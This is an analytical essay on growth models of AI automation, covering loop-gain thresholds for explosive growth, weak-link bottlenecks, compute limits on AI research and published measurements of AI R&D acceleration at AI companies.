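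If AI does 80 per cent of the tasks in software research and 10 per cent of those in chip research, and r is 1 for software and 5 for chips, the matrix is as follows.

| | If software improves by 1% | If chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Software eventually improves by a further | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chips eventually improve by a further | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The two columns are the same because 1 per cent better software and 1 per cent better chips each add 1 per cent to the number of AI researchers. Those extra researchers raise software research input by 0.8 per cent, and with r at 1 this eventually improves software by 0.8 per cent. They raise chip research input by only 0.1 per cent, but with r at 5 this improves chips by 0.5 per cent.

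If chips improve by 1 per cent, then in the next round software improves by 0.8 per cent and chips by 0.5, which adds 1.3 per cent more AI researchers. In the round after that, software improves by 1.04 per cent and chips by 0.65, for a total of 1.69. Each round is 1.3 times the size of the one before, so growth explodes. With software alone, each round would be only 0.8 times the size of the one before, and with chips alone only 0.5 times.

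The number 1.3 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a combination of changes without altering their proportions, which here are 0.8 parts software to 0.5 parts chips. In a larger network with unequal columns, the proportions may take several rounds to settle, but almost any initial improvement includes some of the fastest-growing combination, which eventually outgrows the rest. Growth therefore explodes from almost any starting point if the largest eigenvalue is above 1, while every combination eventually shrinks from round to round if it is below 1.

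The two-technology condition gives the same answer. Subtracting the help each technology gives itself from its own diminishing returns leaves 0.2 for software and 0.5 for chips, as fractions of β. The product of these is 0.1. The spillovers, also as fractions of β, are 0.8 and 0.5, and their product is 0.4, which is larger.

### The condition for the whole economy

The full model adds general research and the production of goods. The number of AI workers then depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how many dollars people spend on chips. Doubling any of these doubles the number of AI workers. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, the number of AI workers, N, is

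N = cSHY

where c is a constant. To find the loop gain, let N rise by 1 per cent and add up how much this eventually raises S, H and Y. Growth explodes if the total is above 1:

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1 − α) > 1

Here each f is the share of a sector's current human work that AI takes over, and 1 − α is labour's share of the economy before this automation, about 0.6.

| Sector | What 1% more AI workers eventually adds | Contribution if AI did every task |
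|---|---|---|
| Software research | fS·rS per cent better software | 1.0 |
| Chip research | fH·rH per cent better chips | 5.0 |
| Production of goods | fY per cent more output | 1.0 |
| General research | fA·rA/(1 − α) per cent more output | 0.53 |

The software and chip terms are the ones in the matrix. General research has its effect by raising output. With fA per cent more research input, technology eventually improves by fA·rA per cent, and the growth of ordinary capital brings the increase in output to fA·rA/(1 − α) per cent. In the production of goods, AI workers add fY per cent to the labour supply. This directly raises output by (1 − α)·fY per cent, and the growth of ordinary capital brings the total increase to fY per cent.

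Software and chips do not need this adjustment because they raise the number of AI workers directly. Without them, the sum is just fY + fA·rA/(1 − α), which is the one-sector condition in another form. With all research automated, AI would have to take over about 47 per cent of goods tasks to meet this condition, as before.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe the threshold in terms of money, with growth exploding when each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In their example, AI does 20 per cent of the tasks that workers used to do in every sector. The four terms are then 0.2 for goods, 0.2 for software, 1.0 for chips and 0.11 for general research, which add up to a loop gain of about 1.5.

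### From 13 per cent to 100 per cent

With these values, the amount of automation needed depends greatly on where it happens.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Loop gain for an automated share f | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.53f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | About 100% |

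The top figure is low mainly because the model includes improvements in software and chips. If investment were the only way to increase the number of AI workers, general research and goods production would contribute 1.53f, and the threshold for equal automation would be 65 per cent.

A task in chip research counts five times as much as one in software research or in making final goods, and about nine times as much as one in general research. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says chip research counts about ten times as much as final goods, but the condition gives five.) The average level of automation is therefore a poor guide for a society that wants to avoid an explosion. Automating a quarter of the tasks in chip research alone would cross the threshold, while automating a tenth of the tasks in every sector would not.

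Below the threshold, automation can still speed up growth a great deal. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect rises steeply near the threshold. A loop gain of 0.8 multiplies the effect of an outside improvement by 5, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. Measured growth might therefore show little sign that the threshold is near, because the last few percentage points of automation raise growth more than all the earlier ones combined.

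Software research is almost exactly at the threshold when AI does all of it but no other research, so the outcome depends on chips. With λ equal to β, the growth rate of software is proportional to C^λ, where C is computing power. The world's stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Davidson and colleagues. If λ were 0.5 and that pace continued, software's growth rate would double every 14 months. Growth would accelerate without a singularity, because computing power would be growing at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to the software. For a singularity, better software would also have to make computing power grow faster, through chip research or through higher output and more investment.

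### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation to see how long an explosion might take, assuming that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. The loop gain is about 1.33, of which software supplies 1 and chip research 0.25. The simulation reaches a singularity in about six years.

| Automation | Loop gain | Time to the singularity |
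|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 years |

(The paper's running text swaps the times for 15 and 20 per cent. The order here comes from the note to its chart, and it is the only one that makes sense, because more automation of every sector cannot slow this model down.)

The case with the highest loop gain is not the fastest, because the gain measures how much comes back in each round but not how long a round takes. In the simulation, software starts out improving by 110 per cent a year and chip quality by 37 per cent. Full automation of software research puts most of the feedback in the sector that moves fastest. With 20 per cent automation everywhere, about two thirds of the feedback runs through chip research, which moves at a third of the speed. (If 110 per cent is a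 continuously compounded rate, software efficiency triples each year. That agrees with the estimate Davidson and colleagues cite elsewhere, that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two thirds a year.)

The six years start when AI has taken over all software research, so they are not a forecast from today. They also depend on investment rates that Davidson and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Because no computer can simulate infinite growth, they date the singularity to when growth passes 200 per cent a year. On a simple hyperbola, growth would become infinite 1/(2ε) years later, which is six months if ε is 1 and two years if ε is 0.25. "Singularity within six years" therefore means that growth passes 200 per cent a year within that time. This cut-off makes the result more useful, since an economy that tripled its output every year would already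 be extraordinary.

Close to the threshold, output can take far longer to diverge, and Davidson and colleagues note that it might take many decades. Growth may therefore not change dramatically soon after an economy reaches 13 per cent automation.

### How much rests on the chip estimate

Chip research accounts for two thirds of the loop gain under equal automation. The next table shows how the thresholds change when one estimate varies and the others are held fixed.

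| Change | All sectors equally | Software and chip research | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% | 100% |
| rH = 2.5 instead of 5 | 20% | 29% | 100% |
| rH = 1 instead of 5 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| rS = 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% | 18% | No explosion |
| rS = 2 instead of 1 | 12% | 14% | 50% |
| rA = 0 instead of 0.32 | 14% | 17% | 100% |

Whether r for software is above or below 1 has long been debated, but it hardly affects the economy-wide threshold of 13 per cent. It matters a great deal for an explosion in software alone, and for how soon an explosion would come. For the economy-wide threshold, it is more important to check the estimate for chips, which has had much less attention.

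The estimate of 5 may be too high for this purpose. It comes from dividing the growth of chip density, about 35 per cent a year, by the growth in the number of researchers, about 7 per cent. This leaves out the computers that chip designers have used for decades to lay out and check circuits, which improved along with the chips. If computers already did a tenth of the research tasks, and their power grew by 37 per cent a year, research input grew by about 10 per cent a year instead of 7. That would lower r to 3.5 and raise the threshold for equal automation to 17 per cent. The threshold for chip research alone would rise from 20 per cent to 29. Counting the growth in other chip research equipment could lower r further.

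This also means that part of the loop between chips and chip research has existed for decades without an explosion. The model is consistent with that history, because automating a tenth of the tasks at an r of 3.5 gives a loop gain of only 0.35. Even if computers already did a third of chip research, the same calculation would lower r to about 2.1, for a loop gain of about 0.7.

Forethought, where Davidson works, also seems to doubt that the historical figure is a good guide to the future. In a companion piece based on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors on the paper, Forethought estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has taken over AI research. The estimates are roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology, and 80 per cent for chip production, in which people use AI's output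 to make more chips. The software figure is what one would expect if r is about 1. But if r for fully automated chip research were reliably 5, the figure for chip technology should be close to 100 per cent, not 65.

The model counts some of the gains from better software and chips twice, because its estimate for general research comes from total factor productivity for the whole American economy, which already includes them. The error is small. Even if general research contributed nothing, the threshold for equal automation would rise only from 13 to 14 per cent.

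A larger worry is that the model uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so plenty of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. With 13 per cent of tasks automated, a thousand times as many AI workers would raise a sector's labour input about 2.5-fold, and a million times as many would raise it sixfold. The remaining 87 per cent of tasks never set a limit, even though the same number of people do them. Davidson and colleagues say that this rules out bottlenecks by assumption, and that they consider bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI. They also find that explosive growth is still possible with bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. But the 13 per cent threshold comes from the version without bottlenecks, and they describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

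### Why 26 per cent of AI research is not f

Davidson and colleagues argue that economists can now measure what the condition requires, because the labour share, the returns to research and the automated share "are all observable". The automated share is harder to observe than this suggests. AI companies have begun to publish figures that resemble it, but these figures measure something else.

The most detailed figures on how much AI research is automated come from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.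 The automated share that month was therefore 0, 26 or over 90 per cent, depending on what counts as automation. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures, which would make them more reliable but would not settle which one to use in a growth model.

The 13 per cent threshold applies to every sector at once, so 26 per cent in software research alone would not make growth explosive. The threshold for software research alone is about 100 per cent, and even if fS were 0.26, it would add only 0.26 to the loop gain. For growth to explode, AI would also have to do about 15 per cent of chip research, or make up the difference elsewhere.

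There is also no good reason to set fS at 0.26. In the model, the exponent f determines how much research input rises when the number of AI workers rises and the number of people stays the same. At f = 0.26, doubling the AI workers raises research input by about 20 per cent. The effect could be much smaller if a person still has to approve each step of the work Claude leads, because doubling the agents would then mostly lengthen the queue for approval. It could also be larger, since Claude does many tasks in projects that people lead. A count of who leads which work doesn't show which of these cases holds.

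Shares of code have a similar problem. The Decoder reports that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and that human code review has become the bottleneck there. In a model with an elasticity of 1, the weight on a task is the share of researchers' time it took before automation. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies this to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, as Kwa assumes, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. By the same reasoning, f would be about 0.5 even if AI wrote all the code, as long as people did everything else.

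Even the 2.8 may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, the middle of that range, lowers the gain per researcher to about 2. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, such as a chart or web page that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree. AI research also depends on computing power for experiments, so it speeds up less than researchers' output does. Using a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa finds that a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would speed up AI research as a whole by only about 1.8 times.

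OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests which tasks would keep f below 1. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than its measures of coding and experiments do. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, fS could come close to 1, the value that the six-year simulation assumes from the start.

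The pace of progress is a better guide to what automation has achieved so far. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the earlier rate is for March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can check little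 of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considers most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A twofold speed-up is strong evidence that AI contributes to research, but it does not give f either, because estimating f also requires knowing how much AI labour produced the speed-up. If a company ran a hundred times as many equally capable agents, with the same staff and the same computing power for experiments, and its research went twice as fast, f would be about 0.15 with λ at 1. With λ at 0.5, research input must have quadrupled, and f would be about 0.3. In practice the agents also become more capable and take on new tasks, so f changes during the measurement. A company could reduce this problem by giving randomly chosen teams several times as many agents of the same model and comparing how much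 their research speeds up.

Such an experiment would still measure only fS. The published figures all describe research at AI companies, but fH, the share of chip research that AI does, carries most of the weight in the 13 per cent threshold. Judging how close the economy is to that threshold would require the same kind of evidence from companies that design chips and companies that make chipmaking equipment.

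## Allowing for tasks that machines cannot do

The 13 per cent threshold does not account for bottlenecks, which many kinds of work have. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that is hard to improve. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ per cent more of it relative to the other.

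### From plentiful machines to a ceiling on output

Suppose production consists of many tasks, and X is how much of each task the economy performs. Output is then

Y = A × [average of X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity, σ, determines what kind of average this is. If σ is very large, the average is close to the ordinary mean, and a high value in one task offsets a low value in another. At σ = 1 it is the geometric mean, and at σ = 0.5 it is the harmonic mean, in which low values count for much more than high ones. As σ approaches zero, only the lowest value matters.

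The table shows output when machines do half the tasks and one unit of labour does the other half, with A at 1.

| Units of machines | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 20 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 3.996 | 63 | 532 |

In the right-hand column, once there are many machines, each extra one adds about half a unit of output. An economy that saves enough can keep growing just by adding machines, and if machines also keep getting better, its growth rate rises without limit. In the middle column, output rises with the square root of the number of machines. Growth can still explode if the loop gain is above 1, so partial automation may be enough. In the left-hand column, output stays below 4 however many machines are added.

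More generally, if σ is below 1 and machines do a share f of the tasks, output stays below

A L (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, automating 90 per cent of tasks puts the ceiling on output at 100 times what people could make alone, and automating 99 per cent puts it at 10,000 times. Growth beyond the ceiling depends on automating more tasks, on people getting better at the tasks they have left, or on new ideas, which may need human researchers.

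### Why the best machines earn so little

In the left-hand column, a hundred machines perform half of all tasks but earn only about 1 per cent of income. Their work has become so plentiful that its price has collapsed, and people spend most of their money on what remains scarce. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, so overall growth depends increasingly on the industries that improve slowly.

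A computer chip, for example, holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). If σ were above 1, that share should have risen.

Baumol's effect can also hold down capital's share of income even when machines do almost every task. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 per cent, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third.

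### When research has weak links

Aghion and colleagues also apply this reasoning to the equation for new ideas, in a case where machines take over some research tasks and then no more. If σ is above 1, machines eventually dominate research even if they started with only a few tasks, and growth explodes under much the same conditions as when research is fully automated. If σ is exactly 1, the long-run growth rate rises permanently. If σ is below 1, research speeds up for a while, but human researchers then limit its pace. The level of ideas ends up higher, and growth returns to the rate set by growth in the number of researchers.

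The result changes if automation continues. Let machines take over a fraction q of the remaining human research tasks each year, and let the number of researchers grow at the rate n. With λ at 1 and σ below 1, ideas eventually grow at the rate

g = (q/(1−σ) + n)/β

The term in q appears because researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At 2 per cent a year, the number of human tasks halves every 35 years, so a fixed number of researchers can put twice as much effort into each one. Half as many tasks also remain to slow down research. With σ at 0.5, the two effects multiply effective research by four in 35 years, or by about 4 per cent a year. If β is 3.1, ideas then grow by 1.3 per cent a year with no increase in the number of researchers.

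Endless automation of research can produce perfectly steady growth, but only if machines remain plentiful compared with the people doing the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues credit the economist Pascual Restrepo with showing that if automation of goods production outpaces investment, capital becomes the scarce input. Its share of income then approaches 100 per cent, and the economy behaves as if machines did everything.

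### Seventy years of automation, according to ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed to American growth between 1950 and 2023. In their model, a company gives a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines keep improving faster than people would have.

They find that productivity in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Since capital earned about 35 per cent of income, that difference is enough to explain all of the growth. They then calculate that at least 87 per cent of the growth would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but companies had never given them any task that people did in 1950. Machines would have kept doing the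 same third of the tasks, and their share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 per cent.

Nobody kept records of which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. Its answers imply that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic".

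The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of automation. If the true rate was half as high, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The value of σ matters too. The estimate uses 0.3, but at 0.1 the lost growth is 57 per cent, and at 0.5 it is 134 per cent, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The historical account is plausible, but one input is very uncertain, so I would not treat the 87 per cent as a measurement.

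The estimate of automation's share of past growth has also changed between drafts. In a February 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the two economists put it at around half. The 87 per cent comes from version 0.4, dated 29 March, which warns that the numbers may change again. In the February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), productivity growth from machines was at least 5 points a year higher than from all other sources combined. In the March abstract, it is at least 3 points a year higher than from labour.

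### What infinitely good software would be worth

The same model gives a simple formula for an extreme case. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Those tasks stop holding anything back, and output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
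|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. With σ at 0.3, an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP to represent all cognitive work, assuming it earns half of labour income. With the same σ, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 per cent (they report 18). Charles Jones, in an essay summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), instead lets AI replace half of all inputs. He also gets 19 per cent, which is what the formula gives for σ = 0.2.

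These figures are too low for the long run because they assume that nothing else changes, so everyone who used to do cognitive work now does nothing. If these people instead moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour available there, the gain in the same model, with σ at 0.3, would rise from 19 per cent to about 48 per cent. If people then invested until capital had grown as much as output, output would end up about 2.7 times as high. This would still be a one-off gain, and retraining half the workforce could take decades.

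The formula also leaves out new ideas. Infinite software would be worth little if it only replaced today's software, but the software in the earlier sections does research on everything else.

### Two projections to 2075

To include research, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up the production of ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They then run the model forward in two ways.

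In the first scenario, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate estimated for private business. Annual growth in income per person rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the very long run, growth explodes if machines can eventually do everything, but if 3 per cent of tasks stay human for ever, it eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. For the next 75 years, the two paths are almost identical.

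In the second projection, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, about twice the historical rate, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

These numbers have also changed. In Jones's slides from 1 May 2026 for a talk titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth is slightly faster if past trends continue, and the highest marked rate in the fast case is 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response from July, dates that 13 per cent rate to 2040 and says the paper now uses a σ of 0.2. Lowering σ should slow growth, so other parts of the model must have changed too.

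### How fast human tasks would have to disappear

Davidson and colleagues found that growth can still explode with σ below 1 if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The ceiling on output implies a simple version of this condition for AI software.

Suppose that each 1 per cent improvement in software removes ν per cent of the research tasks that people still do. If those tasks are what limits research, research input is proportional to A^(ν/(1−σ)). Putting this into the equation for new ideas gives

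dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λν/(1−σ) − β)

Growth then explodes if

ν > (1−σ)/r

On a fixed stock of chips, r must still be above 1, because removing human bottlenecks cannot make research faster than full automation would.

One case in the section on AI researchers has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Software starts out improving at a rate of 1 a year and reaches a singularity after 10 years if machines do all the research. In this case, if σ is 0.5, ν has to be above 0.42.

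| Remaining human tasks removed by each doubling of software | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 24% | Growth fades |
| 27% | Singularity after 25 years |
| 29% or more | Singularity after about 10 years, as with full automation |

Only a narrow range of automation rates separates no explosion from one at full speed, so weak links need not slow an explosion much, but a modest shortfall in automation can prevent one. At a σ of 0.3, each doubling would have to automate at least a third of the remaining tasks, compared with a quarter at 0.5.

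Removing a constant fraction of tasks per doubling can produce a singularity, because the doublings come faster and faster, whereas removing a constant fraction per year gives the steady growth that Aghion and colleagues describe.

In every explosive case, the share of tasks left to people falls to zero by the date of the singularity, so a true singularity is impossible here too if some tasks always require people. Research input might still grow a great deal. If people's share of research tasks fell from 50 per cent to 2 per cent and stayed there, the ceiling on research input would rise 625-fold.

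Jones and Tonetti give an approximate condition of their own, which is easier to compare with data. It applies to the case in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines currently take over each year, growth eventually explodes when

0.5 + x/(1−σ) > 3

The 0.5 is how much people improve at each task every year, and the 3 is the current growth of total output, both in per cent. With σ at 0.3, x has to be above 1.75 for growth to explode. Based on ChatGPT's answers, x is about 4 for the computer industry and 1.7 for private business. The slow projection is thus almost exactly at the threshold, and the difference is far too small for a chatbot's judgement to settle whether growth ever explodes. This matters little for the next few decades, because growth near the threshold changes slowly.

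### Brilliant machines in a slow laboratory

Research may have more or fewer weak links than the economy as a whole. Benjamin Jones models how weak links affect a laboratory that can spend its budget on people or machines. His preferred elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is about 0.5 (he writes it as θ = −1, where σ = 1/(1−θ)). If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.25. If AI can do only half of those machine tasks, and the rest still need microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, the factor is 1.44.

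With the same third and the same σ, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5. The laboratory does better because it no longer spends money on the tasks that machines have made free, so it has 1.5 times as much to spend on everything else.

AI speeds up research far more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at those it already does. If people start out doing half the tasks, infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of that half would make research at most 4 times as fast, while taking over 90 per cent of it would make research up to 225 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least about half of what human researchers now do, however capable it was. If it took over 80 per cent, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough.

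These factors describe the immediate jump in speed, before ideas get harder to find. They also vary by field. Benjamin Jones thinks superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but experiments take up much of the work in drug development and particle physics. He also warns of a double bottleneck, because even if research speeds up in some fields, overall productivity will depend on the fields where it does not.

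The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones. They looked at hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that a team's weaker members had a disproportionate effect on its results. The estimate for the median field was close to 0.5. But the study compared people with other people, so it is much weaker evidence about how well an AI system could stand in for a weak colleague.

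*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides a more direct measurement, from programming. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted AI tools. It compared each one with a similar developer a year earlier, so that hidden use of AI would not distort the comparison. The effects below are for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

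| What they measured | Level after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, such as reviewing code. They also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users take time to find good ones.

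This is some of the best evidence that weak links limit AI today, because it follows the same work through several stages. But it has limits as an estimate of σ. A release has no fixed size, so developers may have put more into each one. The data leave out most software that companies build for their own use. People also still did the reviewing, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if AI did that too.

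### Is σ the right thing to argue about?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. Economists have good reasons for a σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of published estimates that argues for a mean elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They regard these figures as upper limits on σ, because companies can also respond to cheap capital by giving machines new tasks. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

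Some of the dispute over short-run and long-run elasticities may therefore be about wording. A company with faster programmers has to wait for its code reviewers over the first few months, but over several years it can change how it reviews code or automate the reviewing. One economist may say that the elasticity is higher in the long run, and another that σ is unchanged but machines do more of the tasks, and both can make the same prediction. It would be a mistake, though, to use an elasticity measured over months, while the division of tasks is fixed, to predict an economy in which that division is changing quickly.

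Bayesian Investor accepts a low σ but disputes the pace of automation, arguing that σ stops limiting what automation can do once human labour is no longer a weak link. The post's predictions are robots that match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Its main evidence is AI's rapid improvement at cognitive tasks, which Bayesian Investor expects to carry over to physical ones.

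That last step is the weakest. Jones and Tonetti list jobs they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the breakthrough races of 2005. But Jones and Tonetti's slow projection has a similar weakness, because it assumes that machines will take over tasks about as they did between 1950 and 2023, when almost every machine was built for a narrow purpose. If one system can learn most jobs, machines could take over the remaining difficult tasks much faster than that record suggests. In another version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls faster growth "distinctly possible" but argues that it requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which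 would delay the largest gains.

Bayesian Investor's post also raises the question of what a human task is essential for, which σ does not measure. Dementia care and professional sport may always need humans, but neither is needed to build robots, chips or power stations. If machines could do everything required to build those, their output could grow explosively until energy or some other physical input ran short. This growth might barely show up in GDP. With σ below 1, robots and chips would become so cheap that most spending would go to the remaining human services, and measured GDP would grow about as slowly as those services did.

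## Allowing for scarce computing power in AI research

Even if AI could do every task that human researchers do, it would still have to test its ideas, usually by training models. Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, but it may not let them run more experiments.

Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the work that precedes a final run, including trials at various sizes, synthetic data production and models that are never released. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which follow the leading companies, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according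 to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

### Researchers and experiments as separate inputs

Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs in the same kind of average that describes weak links in the wider economy. Let N be the number of effective researchers and E the computing power for experiments. Research input is then

R = [γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on experiments and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers. When AI does all the research, N rises in proportion to the level of software, A, while E stays fixed. Putting this into the equation for new ideas gives three cases.

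| Elasticity | Research input when researchers become plentiful | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | None if ideas get harder to find |
| σ = 1 | Grows in proportion to A^(1−γ) | (1−γ)r above 1 |
| σ above 1 | Grows in proportion to A | r above 1 |

In the first row, any positive β makes growth fade once research input is close to its ceiling, even if r is very high.

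Even with fixed computing power, the limit on how much extra researchers can speed up research may be high. If researchers and experiments start with equal weight, unlimited researchers would at most double research input when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, but would raise it up to 32-fold when σ is 0.83. Davidson uses the second value in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and puts the limit at a speed-up of about 30 times.

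But a 32-fold speed-up would not last long. Suppose software efficiency had been tripling every year, λ and β are both 1, and research suddenly ran at the ceiling. Software would improve 32-fold in about 11 months, a gain that would have taken a little over three years at the old pace. By then, ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would have slowed to its old pace and would still be slowing.

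At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the threshold for r rises. If a company spends its money efficiently, γ is the share of its research budget that goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion was for research computing and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. That leaves at most $2.9 billion for research staff, so computing took at least 59 per cent of the research budget. With γ at 0.59, r would have to be above 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure, which counts both staff and chips as research input, is 1. (The $4.1 billion includes final training runs and probably some AI agents, which count as researchers here, so the true γ could be lower.)

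### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies responded as computing became cheaper. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

ln(E/N) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

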